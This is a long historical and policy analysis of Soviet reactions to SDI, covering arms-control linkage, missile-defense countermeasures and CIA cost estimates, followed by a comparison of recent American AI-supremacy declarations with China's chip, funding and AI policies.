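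Gorbachev's growing control over the military also matters more for the months after February. At Reykjavik the Defense Ministry had agreed to eliminate intermediate-range missiles only as part of the package. Many officers saw untying the package as a surrender to Reagan, but at first nobody wanted to oppose Gorbachev openly.

The dispute was sharpest over the Oka, a new Soviet missile that NATO called the SS-23. Its tested range was 400 kilometers, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Shultz insisted that the treaty cover it anyway, saying that the United States would otherwise have to deploy a similar missile in Europe. Gorbachev agreed on 14 April. Akhromeyev, who normally attended such meetings, was invited only to the part after Gorbachev had agreed, but the next day's newspapers implied that he had been there throughout. Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov called the concession a "state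 crime".

At the end of May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed in central Moscow. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with the more loyal Dmitry Yazov. Officers who kept objecting to the loss of the Oka faced threats of party discipline, and the military gave in about a week before the treaty was signed.

Gorbachev had therefore made both of his main concessions before he removed Sokolov. Better control over the military helps explain how the treaty survived until December, but not why he untied the package in February. In March 1986, when he first suggested being less afraid of SDI, he was still trying to keep the defense establishment's support. Eleven months later, he had failed to get the package accepted and Reagan was running out of time. Together with Yakovlev's argument, these circumstances probably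 best explain the timing.

### Objections in the strategic talks until 1989

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington in December 1987. (Podvig's article puts the summit in September, but the State Department's *Soviet Union, October 1986–January 1989* confirms December.) When Reagan said at the summit that the United States intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev told him to go ahead. "I think you're wasting money," he added. "I don't think it will work."

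Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union effectively dropped the issue at this summit. Westwick disagrees, and the later record mostly supports him. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Gorbachev still argued that SDI would open the way to space weapons that could hit targets on Earth. An American government study found Soviet officials apparently unanimous in their public opposition through 1988, though less intense since 1986. Above all, Soviet negotiators continued to link SDI to the strategic arms reduction talks (START), which covered the missiles an American defense would be built to stop.

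The two accounts are closer than they seem. Gorbachev could have stopped expecting SDI to work while his negotiators kept asking for limits, since they lost little by asking while START was unfinished anyway. His remark in Washington also looks like a way to avoid another breakdown like Reykjavik. But it is hard to call the issue closed when Moscow still made a strategic treaty depend on it.

The decisive Soviet retreat came in 1989, before the two foreign ministers met in Wyoming, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze separated SDI from START without the approval of the agency heads who normally settled Soviet arms-control positions. They included the defense minister and the heads of the KGB and the VPK. Westwick considers their organizations the main drivers of the Soviet response to SDI.

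By then SDI had become less threatening, because the program was turning from beam weapons toward Brilliant Pebbles, which could not attack the ground. This would explain the retreat if fear of space-based lasers had sustained linkage. But the SDI office had not yet formally adopted the new design, and Shevardnadze acted without the Soviet military's consent, which he would have had less reason to do if the design had reassured them. Gorbachev had also reshaped the Politburo, and the officials most worried about SDI could no longer hold up a treaty over it.

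## Cheap countermeasures and what they cost

Soviet leaders could safely accept missile cuts without limits on SDI only if they could afford the countermeasures needed to get their remaining missiles through an American defense. Soviet spokesmen claimed that these would be cheap, but their figures varied. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* cites a January 1985 Washington Post report of a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as SDI. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'* reported that Velikhov said at a Moscow press conference in December 1985 that the Soviet responses would be twice as "cost-effective" as SDI. If he meant that they would cost half as much, his figure was at least 25 times the earlier one.

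### How a missile gets through

A layered defense attacks a missile while its engines burn, then the "bus" that releases its warheads, then the warheads as they coast through space, and again as they reenter the atmosphere. The first layer matters most because if it fails, the later layers face many more targets.

The simplest way to weaken the first layer is to shorten the boost phase. The Soviet SS-18 burned for about five minutes and climbed 300 to 400 kilometers before its engines stopped. American studies found that a missile the size of the MX could finish burning in less than a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometers, if it carried 25 percent less payload.

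In the earlier example, 25 lasers that each needed about 4 seconds per missile could stop a launch of 1,000 in a three-minute boost phase. If the missiles burn for only one minute, each laser can destroy about 14, so the defense needs about 70 lasers within range.

A shorter burn time hurts interceptors even more, because they have to fly to the target. With a third of the time, an interceptor can fly only a third as far and cover a ninth of the area, so the defense needs roughly nine times as many satellites. Particle beams would also fail, since they cannot penetrate far into the atmosphere, where the missile would finish its burn. In his 1984 background paper for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Ashton Carter called fast-burning missiles a potent and perhaps decisive answer to almost every idea for boost-phase defense.

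Spinning a missile spreads a laser's heat around the missile's whole circumference, which is π times its width, instead of concentrating it on one side. Huber (1985) argued in *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* that Soviet countermeasures would mostly fail, but accepted that spinning would triple the time a heating laser needed. If a heat-absorbing coating also doubles the energy needed to burn through the skin, the missile takes about 25 seconds to destroy instead of 4. Combined with a one-minute boost phase, this would raise the number of lasers needed within range from 25 to about 400.

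The United States could recover some of the loss by building better lasers. A mirror twice as wide would cut the time needed per missile by three quarters, more than canceling the effect of the spin. Coatings and spinning do nothing against an interceptor that hits the missile at high speed, and Huber argued that they would not help much against lasers that destroy a target with a sudden shock instead of heat.

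Soviet engineers also studied a "modular missile" with several second stages. According to Podvig, they considered giving the SS-18 eight second stages and the SS-24 between five and ten. Each SS-18 would then become eight targets soon after launch, and the defense would lose much of the advantage of shooting early. The engineers estimated that the change would greatly improve the missiles' chances of getting through without much loss of payload.

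For the next 20 minutes the warheads coast through space, where there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* explains that designers can make decoys that look like warheads, or put the warheads inside balloons so that they look like decoys. Suppose each of 1,000 warheads travels with nine convincing decoys, and the defense has 2,000 interceptors that never miss. If the defense can't tell the 10,000 objects apart, it will hit about 200 warheads.

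Huber suggested pushing the balloons with weak laser pulses, since an empty one would move more than one with a warhead inside. Light decoys also burn up on reentry, which leaves only warheads for the last layer of the defense to attack. A decoy needs heavy heat shielding to fool that layer, and it then takes up payload capacity that could have been used for another warhead.

A gliding warhead avoids much of the coasting phase by spending most of its flight in the atmosphere. Sensors and interceptors built for space have trouble finding and reaching it there, and it can change course on the way.

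### Attacking the satellites

The Soviet Union could also attack the defense itself. Carter pointed out that an attacker would need to destroy only enough satellites to open a gap in coverage over its launch sites.

Carter used a hypothetical case to show how hard it would be to protect the satellites. The United States puts lasers in orbit and bars foreign spacecraft from coming within 100 kilometers of them. A Soviet rocket traveling one kilometer per second from the edge of this zone needs 100 seconds to reach a laser, which gives the laser time to shoot it down. But if the Soviets orbit similar lasers, they can strike from thousands of kilometers away, and the United States would have to keep Soviet spacecraft out of most of near-Earth space. Carter thought an attacker would very likely have the advantage over large battle stations in low orbit.

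Huber replied that American satellites could maneuver, carry armor and shoot back. He also thought the United States should deploy 2,000 small weapon carriers instead of 50 large ones, a plan close to Brilliant Pebbles. Using many small satellites would make it harder to open a hole in the defense, though the Soviet Union could respond with more interceptors.

He also argued that an attack on the satellites would warn the United States that nuclear missiles would follow. This was a good objection if the Soviets were planning a surprise attack, but it mattered much less if they were retaliating, because retaliation doesn't depend on surprise.

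The same distinction weakens Huber's main conclusion. He judged countermeasures partly by whether they would let Soviet planners count on destroying particular American missile silos. Even a poor defense could take away that certainty. But Soviet leaders said they worried about their ability to retaliate. For that, they needed enough warheads to get through somewhere, but didn't need to know in advance which ones would.

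Huber was right that some countermeasures interfere with each other. Shielding uses weight that could have gone to decoys. A missile that releases its warheads in the atmosphere to escape attack on the bus can't also release light balloons there, because the air would slow the balloons. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* used this as a general argument for layered defenses, since an attacker would need a different and possibly contradictory measure to defeat each technology. But each added layer also costs the defender money.

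### Nitze's cost test

Paul Nitze, the administration's senior adviser on arms control, based a rule for deciding whether to deploy a defense on this competition. He announced it in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, in a speech titled "On the Road to a More Stable Peace" (State Department, *Editorial Note*). A defense had to be feasible, able to survive an attack and "cost-effective at the margin", according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). The last condition means that adding to the defense must cost less than the extra weapons needed to overcome the addition.

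If a defense fails Nitze's test, the rival can restore its position for less than the defender spends, and has a strong incentive to do so. The test therefore applied McNamara's argument about arms races to budgets. It also addressed a problem inside the administration. A week after the speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam recorded that officials were asking how to square SDI with deep missile cuts, and that the government's normal process was "simply unable to confront" such questions. The Soviets said SDI would force them to build more missiles. Under Nitze's test, the United States would deploy a defense only if offsetting it with more missiles would cost Moscow more than the defense cost the United States.

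Carter had described the same calculation a year earlier. Suppose the United States has to add 20 satellites for every 100 missiles the Soviet Union adds. The defense passes if the satellites cost less than the missiles. Using the CIA's later estimates, 100 of the smallest Soviet long-range missiles, with their mobile launchers, would have cost about 3 to 3.5 billion rubles, so each satellite would have to cost less than about 175 million. The CIA estimated 100 million rubles for a modified communications satellite carrying a small nuclear bomb, including the launch. A battle station with a 10-meter mirror would surely have cost much more than that, while a small interceptor might have passed.

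Supporters of SDI thought the ratio would be far better than five missiles to one satellite. Huber quotes the physicist Robert Jastrow, who calculated that if 100 satellites could defend against 1,400 missiles, only 200 would be needed against 7,000. The Soviet Union would have to add 5,600 missiles to offset 100 more satellites, so the defense would pass the test unless one satellite cost more than 56 missiles and their silos.

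Jastrow relied on preliminary work at the American weapons laboratories, which suggested that the number of satellites had to grow only with the square root of the number of missiles. The laser formula shows how this can happen. If the number of satellites doubles, each covers a smaller area and is closer to its targets, so the average squared distance and the time per missile both fall by half. Twice as many lasers, each working twice as fast, can destroy four times as many missiles.

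The square-root rule works when the launch sites are spread out. If the Soviet Union packed its new missiles into one small area, most of the additional satellites would be far away, and the defense would need to grow almost in proportion to the attack. Huber answered that rebuilding the missile force in one place would be prohibitively expensive for Moscow. But the Soviet Union would need to concentrate only the new missiles, which would need new bases anyway. The rule also does not help interceptors, because each can destroy only one target.

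Jastrow's example covers only one countermeasure, building more missiles. If a Soviet interceptor could destroy a satellite for less than the satellite cost to replace, the Soviet Union would not need 5,600 more missiles. The Heritage Foundation argued that electronics and space launches were getting cheaper while missiles were already a mature technology, so the cost ratio was shifting toward defense. Electronics did get cheaper, but they also improve decoys and anti-satellite weapons.

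Carter wrote that the designs were too vague to allow a proper cost comparison yet. The design was still changing when SDI ended. Nitze was still citing the cost and survivability tests in 1989, according to *America's Cold Warrior*.

### The order of 14 October 1986

On 14 October 1986, Gorbachev told the Politburo that he would accept "only the package". The same day, the Politburo asked the Defense Ministry what strategic forces the country should have if the two superpowers agreed on cuts. In case diplomacy failed, it also told the military and the defense industry to speed up work on countermeasures to a multilayered American defense, especially its space-based part.

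The order led to two programs, which the government approved in the summer of 1987. The Ministry of General Machine Building ran Protivodeystviye ("Counteraction"), which dealt mainly with getting missiles through the defense, and the Ministry of Radio Industry ran Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R"), which dealt with attacking the satellites. These programs were an asymmetric response, one that defeats a rival's system with different and usually cheaper means.

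Protivodeystviye included faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing materials, spinning missiles, new decoys, and maneuvering and gliding warheads. It also included plans to protect missiles on the ground. One idea was to move SS-24 missiles among many shelters so that the Americans would not know which shelters to attack. Another was to build silos for small missiles only 500 to 1,000 meters apart instead of the usual 6 to 10 kilometers. The Americans had considered both ideas for the MX.

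Kontseptsiya-R combined the Kontakt missile with IS-MU, an upgrade of the older Soviet anti-satellite weapon. It also included Amulet, a new interceptor that would let Moscow's missile defenses attack satellites in low orbit. Its designers had until 1989 just to finish a draft.

Much of this work predated the order, and some of the main projects went back to 1984 or earlier. Protivodeystviye appears to have grown out of SP-2000, a broad modernization program for Soviet strategic forces that included a project to launch long-range cruise missiles from helicopters. As in D-20 and SK-1000, the ministries were combining SDI countermeasures with other things they wanted. The Ministry of the Radio Industry, for example, put all its other space projects, including early-warning satellites, into Kontseptsiya-R.

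The Soviet Union never put any of the Protivodeystviye measures into service. Podvig explains that they were contingency plans in case the two sides failed to agree on missile cuts or the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The missile modernization schedule was also a reason to wait. One round had begun around 1983, and the next generation of missiles was not due until about the mid-1990s. Designing countermeasures into that generation would be much cheaper than rebuilding missiles already in service.

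Podvig's view that these plans made Soviet leaders confident enough to pursue cuts is plausible. Most of the projects used proven technology, and by 1987 Soviet experts knew enough about SDI's likely designs to estimate how well the countermeasures would work. But the confidence rested on studies by the military and the ministries, which hoped to get the work. Nobody could check the estimates, because no Soviet missile ever had to get through the American defense.

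### The CIA's price list

In November 1987 the CIA estimated what several possible Soviet responses would cost over ten years. Its analysts divided each weapon into parts, estimated the price of each part in dollars and converted the result to 1982 rubles. They could not say how large the error might be. For most of the weapons they priced the largest number that existing Soviet factories could make.

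The table gives the CIA's figures in billions of rubles. The last column subtracts what the agency expected Moscow to spend on the same weapons without SDI.

| Response | What it would buy | Total cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More missiles | Three types of long-range missile with about 11,500 warheads | 73 | About 37 |
| Bombers and cruise missiles | About 320 bombers, tankers and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 | About 19 |
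| Anti-satellite interceptors | A few hundred, or as many as 1,200 | Under 10, or about 25 | No baseline given |
| Space mines | 60 satellites that could destroy others nearby | 6 | No baseline given |
| Ground-based defenses | 3,200 interceptors and 1,500 radars across the country | 50 | No baseline given |

The extra cost is a better measure of SDI's effect than the total, because about half of the 73 billion rubles for missiles would have gone to the same missiles without SDI.

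Bombers and cruise missiles would fly beneath the defense, but they take hours to arrive, and aircraft are easier to intercept on the way. The Soviet Union would also need new bases and crews for them. The 50 billion for ground-based defenses was more than Moscow had spent buying all its strategic defenses, including air defenses, in the previous ten years.

The cheapest anti-satellite option was to convert 200 SS-20 missiles, at a cost of about 3 billion rubles including the radars to guide them. Since only a small fraction of the American satellites would be over the battle at any time, 200 missiles might be enough to open a gap in the defense. The Soviet Union gave up this option when it agreed in the INF Treaty to destroy the SS-20s.

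The CIA also outlined a limited response that would cost less than 35 billion rubles. It included 200 additional SS-24-class missiles, 50 bombers with their tankers, 200 anti-satellite interceptors and 30 space mines. At the CIA's average prices, these would cost about 18 billion rubles, leaving up to 17 billion for another item that censors removed from the released report. The CIA thought this response would have only a modest effect on the economy.

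With the larger number of interceptors, the costs in the table add up to 187 billion rubles for a full response, of which about 137 billion would be extra. That is consistent with the CIA's figure of "well over a hundred billion" for a comprehensive response. Copying SDI's space weapons would add to the total. The rocket launches alone would cost another 8 to 17 billion, not counting the weapons themselves.

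To judge whether Moscow could afford this, the CIA assumed the economy would grow 2.5 percent a year in the 1990s and that defense would keep its 15 percent share. If spending on everything unrelated to SDI stayed flat, about 185 billion rubles would be available over the decade. If that spending grew 2 percent a year, only about 40 billion would be left.

These figures imply a starting defense budget, D, of about 125 billion rubles a year, because

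D × [(1.025 + 1.025² + … + 1.025¹⁰) − 10] ≈ 1.48D = 185.

The full response would therefore have taken nearly a tenth of all Soviet defense spending in the 1990s, and the limited one about 2.5 percent. Moscow could have paid for the limited response out of economic growth while the rest of the military budget also grew. For the full response, it would have had to cut other weapons or increase the military's share of the economy. Both calculations assume economic growth of 2.5 percent, which the CIA expected only if Gorbachev raised productivity.

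The CIA did not forecast any of these responses or judge whether they would work against an American defense. It had no evidence that the Soviet Union had begun major purchases either to counter SDI or to copy it. It expected Moscow to make the key decisions between 1988 and 1990 and to wait for the five-year plan that began in 1991. Entirely new weapons begun under that plan would probably not enter service until after 2000.

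The CIA nevertheless concluded that Soviet claims of a quick and cheap answer probably understated the difficulty of anything beyond a limited response. Its conclusion differs from Podvig's view mainly because it priced large numbers of additional missiles and aircraft, while the 1987 Soviet programs relied more on improving missiles the country already planned to build. The CIA mentioned decoys and faster-burning engines but did not price them.

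### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union?

Some admirers of Reagan credit SDI with helping to break the Soviet Union. Podvig gives Peter Schweizer's book *Victory* (1994) and a 1997 article by Andrew Busch as examples. He summarizes them as arguing that the United States deliberately moved the arms race into a field where it had an advantage, and that the Soviet system could not keep up.

The evidence strongly suggests that Moscow did not ruin itself by paying for an answer to SDI. The 1985 package probably put no measurable strain on the economy, and the CIA had seen no major purchases by late 1987. The CIA expected Moscow to start buying weapons under the plan that began in 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year.

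The cost of the countermeasures also makes economic ruin unlikely, although Podvig's figures may understate their relative cost. Podvig's short article (2013) says that countermeasures would have cost "no more than five percent" of the Soviet version of SDI. The Soviet estimates in his longer article, which compare the countermeasures with D-20 and SK-1000, cover only Kontseptsiya-R and leave out the missile improvements in Protivodeystviye. SK-1000 also included a shuttle and a space station, so almost anything would look cheap next to it.

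A more careful version of Schweizer and Busch's argument is that the expected cost of competing changed Soviet policy before Moscow had spent the money. The CIA report gives this some support, citing Soviet statements that building advanced defenses while modernizing the missile force would be prohibitively expensive. A senior Soviet scientist told an American colleague that copying SDI would "cause everything else to come to a halt". Gorbachev was trying to modernize industry with the same microelectronics and machine tools that an advanced defense would need. The software for a large missile defense might have run to several million lines of code, while the largest Soviet military programs had a few hundred thousand.

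But most of these costs would have come from copying SDI, which Soviet leaders could choose not to do. *Possible Soviet Responses to the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Lewis 1986), a catalog for the U.S. Air Force, lists "refuse to play" as the first Soviet answer to an American attempt to impose costs. Early Soviet studies had also favored countering SDI over copying it. Work on much of the 1985 package slowed or stopped in 1987.

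Podvig also objects to the timing. In the papers he studied, military efficiency and moving resources to the civilian economy were not prominent topics until about 1988, after the leadership had made its main decisions about SDI. In his 2013 article, he writes that the cost of the arms race was "very far down" the list of Soviet concerns at the time of Reykjavik, and that Gorbachev was more worried about the danger of a continuing nuclear buildup.

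That claim goes further than his evidence. In his longer article, he says the leadership was extremely concerned about the burden of military spending when it approved the 1985 package. Also, Kataev's notes come from the defense industry department, where officials had little reason to raise the subject, so Gorbachev could have worried about the military budget long before it appeared on their agendas.

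Podvig's two statements are compatible if Soviet leaders worried about military spending as a whole but did not see the response to SDI as a large part of it. The CIA's figures fit this reading, since even the full response would have been about a tenth of a military budget that already took 15 percent of national output. SDI may have given Gorbachev another reason to want relief from the arms race, but the missiles, tanks and aircraft the country was already buying were a much stronger reason.

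### Topol-M and the Albatros glider

Podvig finds that SDI encouraged Moscow to invest in missiles. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union started several projects to make its missiles better at defeating a defense, and two of them continued after both SDI and the Soviet Union had ended. American supporters of SDI had also made the economic argument that a missile defense would discourage such investment, because nobody could be sure that the missiles would get through.

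Albatros began in February 1987 as an intercontinental missile with a gliding warhead. NPO Mashinostroyeniya, the only Soviet missile design bureau with no intercontinental missile in development at the time, offered it as another way to defeat the American defense. Podvig notes that it was also a way for the bureau to get a missile project. The government canceled the missile in September 1989 but let the bureau keep working on the glider.

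Two other bureaus received orders for a new single-warhead missile called Universal. The Yuzhnoye bureau in Dnepropetrovsk was to design a version for silos, and a Moscow institute one for mobile launchers. Yuzhnoye had a prototype ready for flight tests by 1991, but the Soviet Union broke up that year, leaving the bureau in independent Ukraine. The Moscow institute took over the whole project and finished the missile, now called Topol-M. Russia put the first two into silos in 1997, and its first regiment of mobile Topol-Ms entered service in 2006.

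Some American analysts hoped that a missile defense would push Moscow away from large missiles with many warheads and toward small ones with a single warhead, which are less attractive targets for a first strike. Topol-M was a missile of this kind. But the Soviet Union was already deploying an earlier single-warhead missile, the Topol, when it started Universal, the program that led to Topol-M, so the shift owed little to SDI.

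Engineers flew the Albatros glider twice in 1990. Podvig says the Soviet breakup interrupted the program, although he also notes flights in 1991 and 1992. Russia tested the glider again in February 2004, this time as part of its response to a new American missile defense. The United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and was about to deploy interceptors in Alaska. In December 2019, the Russian government declared Avangard, a descendant of the glider, operational. It is launched on the SS-19, the missile that Soviet engineers had also chosen for the Naryad-V anti-satellite weapon.

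The anti-satellite weapons had less success. The Soviet Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to stop IS-MU, hoping to strengthen the Soviet position in negotiations. The industry replied that the country would need it to destroy American missile-defense satellites, or could at least use it as a bargaining chip. The armed forces accepted IS-MU in April 1991 and retired it in August 1993. Naryad-V flew only once as a weapon, but its upper stage later became the commercial Briz-K.

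By the first of the four questions, the 2004 glider test was only partly a reaction to the new American plan. Russia had the glider because of a 1987 decision, made partly because a design bureau needed work. The new American defense gave Moscow a reason to revive the project and a public explanation for it.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile defense for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space to attack missiles during the boost phase. In May he said it would cost about $175 billion and be working by the end of his term, in January 2029. Reagan had not given a price or a date for his program in 1983.

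Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing in a joint statement on 8 May 2025. They objected to weapons in orbit and accused Washington of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive arms, much as Andropov had. Later that month the Chinese Foreign Ministry urged the United States to give up the plan and warned of an arms race in space. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was milder, calling the plan a sovereign matter for the United States and suggesting that it might lead to new talks on strategic arms.

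These statements are easy to make and don't mention new weapons. Both countries were already improving their ability to get past American defenses. Avangard had been in service for more than five years, and satellite photographs in 2021 had shown hundreds of new Chinese missile silos under construction. Golden Dome cannot have caused either program, though it may make them easier to expand. The CIA estimated that a complex new Soviet weapon took nine to twelve years to develop. If Russia and China work at a similar pace, a new missile begun in response to Golden Dome would not be ready until the mid-2030s.

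## American AI supremacy goals and China's measures

Reagan announced his goal before SDI had a budget or an office, whereas in AI the costly measures came first. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, two years before the best-known declarations of American AI supremacy, and China had been subsidizing its chipmakers since 2014. Few Chinese measures look like responses to a declaration when we consider when each began, what came just before it, who gained and whether it changed anything beyond rhetoric. When Chinese officials did cite an American action, it usually concerned chips.

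### The declarations and what came with them

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The commission could not fund the program itself, and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* found no specific funding plans in the report. The commission offered little public evidence that Beijing had such a project. American AI companies, some of which were already asking for more government investment, stood to gain from the proposal.

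President Donald Trump's administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to Asia Times, the plan opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and contains more than 90 federal policy actions. In a statement at the front of the plan, which Chiang reproduces, Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance a national security imperative. He signed three executive orders the same day. One set up a program to promote exports of American AI, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. The orders assigned work to departments but provided no new appropriations.

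On 24 November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he described "a race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort needed to the Manhattan Project. This declaration was backed by more hardware than any of the others. The Energy Department already owned some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and Trump told it to combine its national laboratories' computing power and data. According to the University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025), the department would also build a closed-loop platform for AI-run experiments, in which the results of one experiment help choose the next.

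But the president cannot appropriate money by executive order. In December 2025, the Energy Department announced a little over $320 million for the Genesis Mission. The Manhattan Project cost more than $30 billion in today's money, about a hundred times as much. Genesis was also meant to speed up science, whereas the commission had proposed a program to build the first AGI.

By 2026 the language of dominance had become routine. A 2 June order on cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2026) mentions "our global AI dominance" in passing, then gives officials 30 days to start improving the defenses of government networks. A Chinese analyst could learn almost nothing from such a routine phrase, though the deadline is somewhat informative.

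In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* traces the executive order he signed a week later to this speech. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, including software that suggests films. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than the best human minds. Trump's science adviser has until 28 November to propose a new legal definition.

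A foreign reader who saw only the title, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, could think the United States had started a crash program when it had only changed its vocabulary. Trump encouraged that reading. At the White House that day he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and predicted that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. But the accord that he and six technology executives signed at the event was about safety. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, though nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

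On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton to keep the United States ahead in AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it will coordinate federal agencies and deal with companies and the public. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that it has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and recommend government action. This review resembles the study Reagan ordered in April 1983.

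### Chip controls

An earlier and less famous declaration did lead quickly to a costly action. On 16 September 2022, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department required licenses for selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. It also restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories.

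The department set its limit with a simple score, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, could do 624 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Its score was

624 × 8 = 4,992,

just over the limit of 4,800. The rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with others at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed this link to 400 gigabytes, called the result the A800 and went on selling to China.

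In October 2023 the department dropped the data-link test, which brought the A800 under the controls, and added lower limits based on how densely a chip packed its computing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 296 × 8 = 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to the fast memory used in AI chips and restricted sales to about 140 more companies and organizations, most of them Chinese.

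The controls were costly for the United States as well as for China. When the Trump administration began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. The cost shows that Washington was serious, but it does not show what its goal was. Biden officials said they aimed to slow Chinese military uses of AI, but holding back the whole Chinese AI industry would have required many of the same controls.

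Trump loosened the controls even as his declarations grew bolder. In May 2025 his administration scrapped a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that Biden had introduced in his last week in office. In July, nine days before the Action Plan, Nvidia said it would be able to sell the H20 to China again. On 8 December, two weeks after launching Genesis, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's score.

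Supporters of selling powerful chips to China, a seemingly odd policy in a race with no second place, argued that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would be slower to build their own industry. On this view, "dominance" meant market share, and the export program announced with the Action Plan fits that meaning well. A Chinese official who heard only the word "dominance" could not have known whether to expect tighter controls or a sales campaign.

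### Chinese programs that predate the declarations

China declared its own leadership goal long before the American commission's report. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target of a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by then, and related industries worth ten times as much.

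The government started its main chip fund even earlier, in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, largely to reduce China's dependence on imported chips. It added a second fund of 204 billion yuan in October 2019, five months after the United States restricted sales to the telecommunications company Huawei, and a third fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, after two rounds of American chip controls. The third fund is as large as the first two combined. The controls probably made the third fund easier to justify, but the commission's call for an AGI program cannot have, because it came six months after the fund.

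In 2022 anticorruption investigators opened cases against several people who had run the chip fund, including its chief executive. The government still raised a larger third fund, which suggests that it considered the need urgent. The decision may also mean that chipmakers and local governments had become used to the money.

The decision to create a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan is harder to date. The fund, whose main investors included the chip fund, was registered in January 2025, two months after the commission's report, six weeks after the new controls on memory chips and shortly after Biden's worldwide licensing rule. Any of these events might have influenced the decision, or the managers might have been carrying out a plan from the previous year.

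The Chinese government must have written most of AI Plus, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, before the American Action Plan came out. Premier Li Qiang had introduced the name in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024. Several ministries had to agree on the text, and the State Council approved it on 31 July 2025, only eight days after the American plan came out, then published it on 26 August. The American plan can at most have hurried the decision, as was true of the event just before the Kontakt decision.

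The targets in AI Plus are also mostly domestic. The government wants new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential uses by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The fields it aims to change include manufacturing, science, consumer services, health care and public administration. Officials worried about slow growth and an aging workforce would have wanted much of this even if the United States had said nothing about AI supremacy.

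In October 2025, Chinese party leaders published guidelines for the five-year plan that the legislature adopted in March 2026. The guidelines called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other core technologies. China depended on foreign suppliers in these fields, and the United States had restricted exports to China in several of them. These priorities are therefore good evidence that American controls affected Chinese planning, even though self-reliance in technology had been a Chinese goal for decades. The plan's timing is not evidence of this, because it followed a fixed schedule.

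### Chinese steps that answered American acts

Some Chinese measures came so soon after American ones that coincidence is unlikely. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted memory chips, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have uses in chips and weapons. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, with extra checks on sales for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. Chinese officials defended the controls by complaining about the American ownership rule. Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, and both governments suspended their measures for a year.

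The speed of the Chinese response suggests that Beijing had prepared at least some of these options in advance. If so, the American measures explain the timing of the response but not why officials had designed the options. The suspensions also suggest that both governments valued their controls partly as bargaining chips.

China's limits on buying American chips are the best candidates for a reaction to words. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible security flaws in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers to put tracking functions in exported chips. Congress had not passed such a law, and Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden controls. The American Action Plan, published eight days earlier, had also recommended exploring ways to check where chips were. Chinese regulators were therefore reacting to a proposal, much as McNamara had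 expected of a state faced with a "realistically potential" action. However, the proposal was a narrow one about a product that Chinese companies were buying, and had little to do with supremacy in general.

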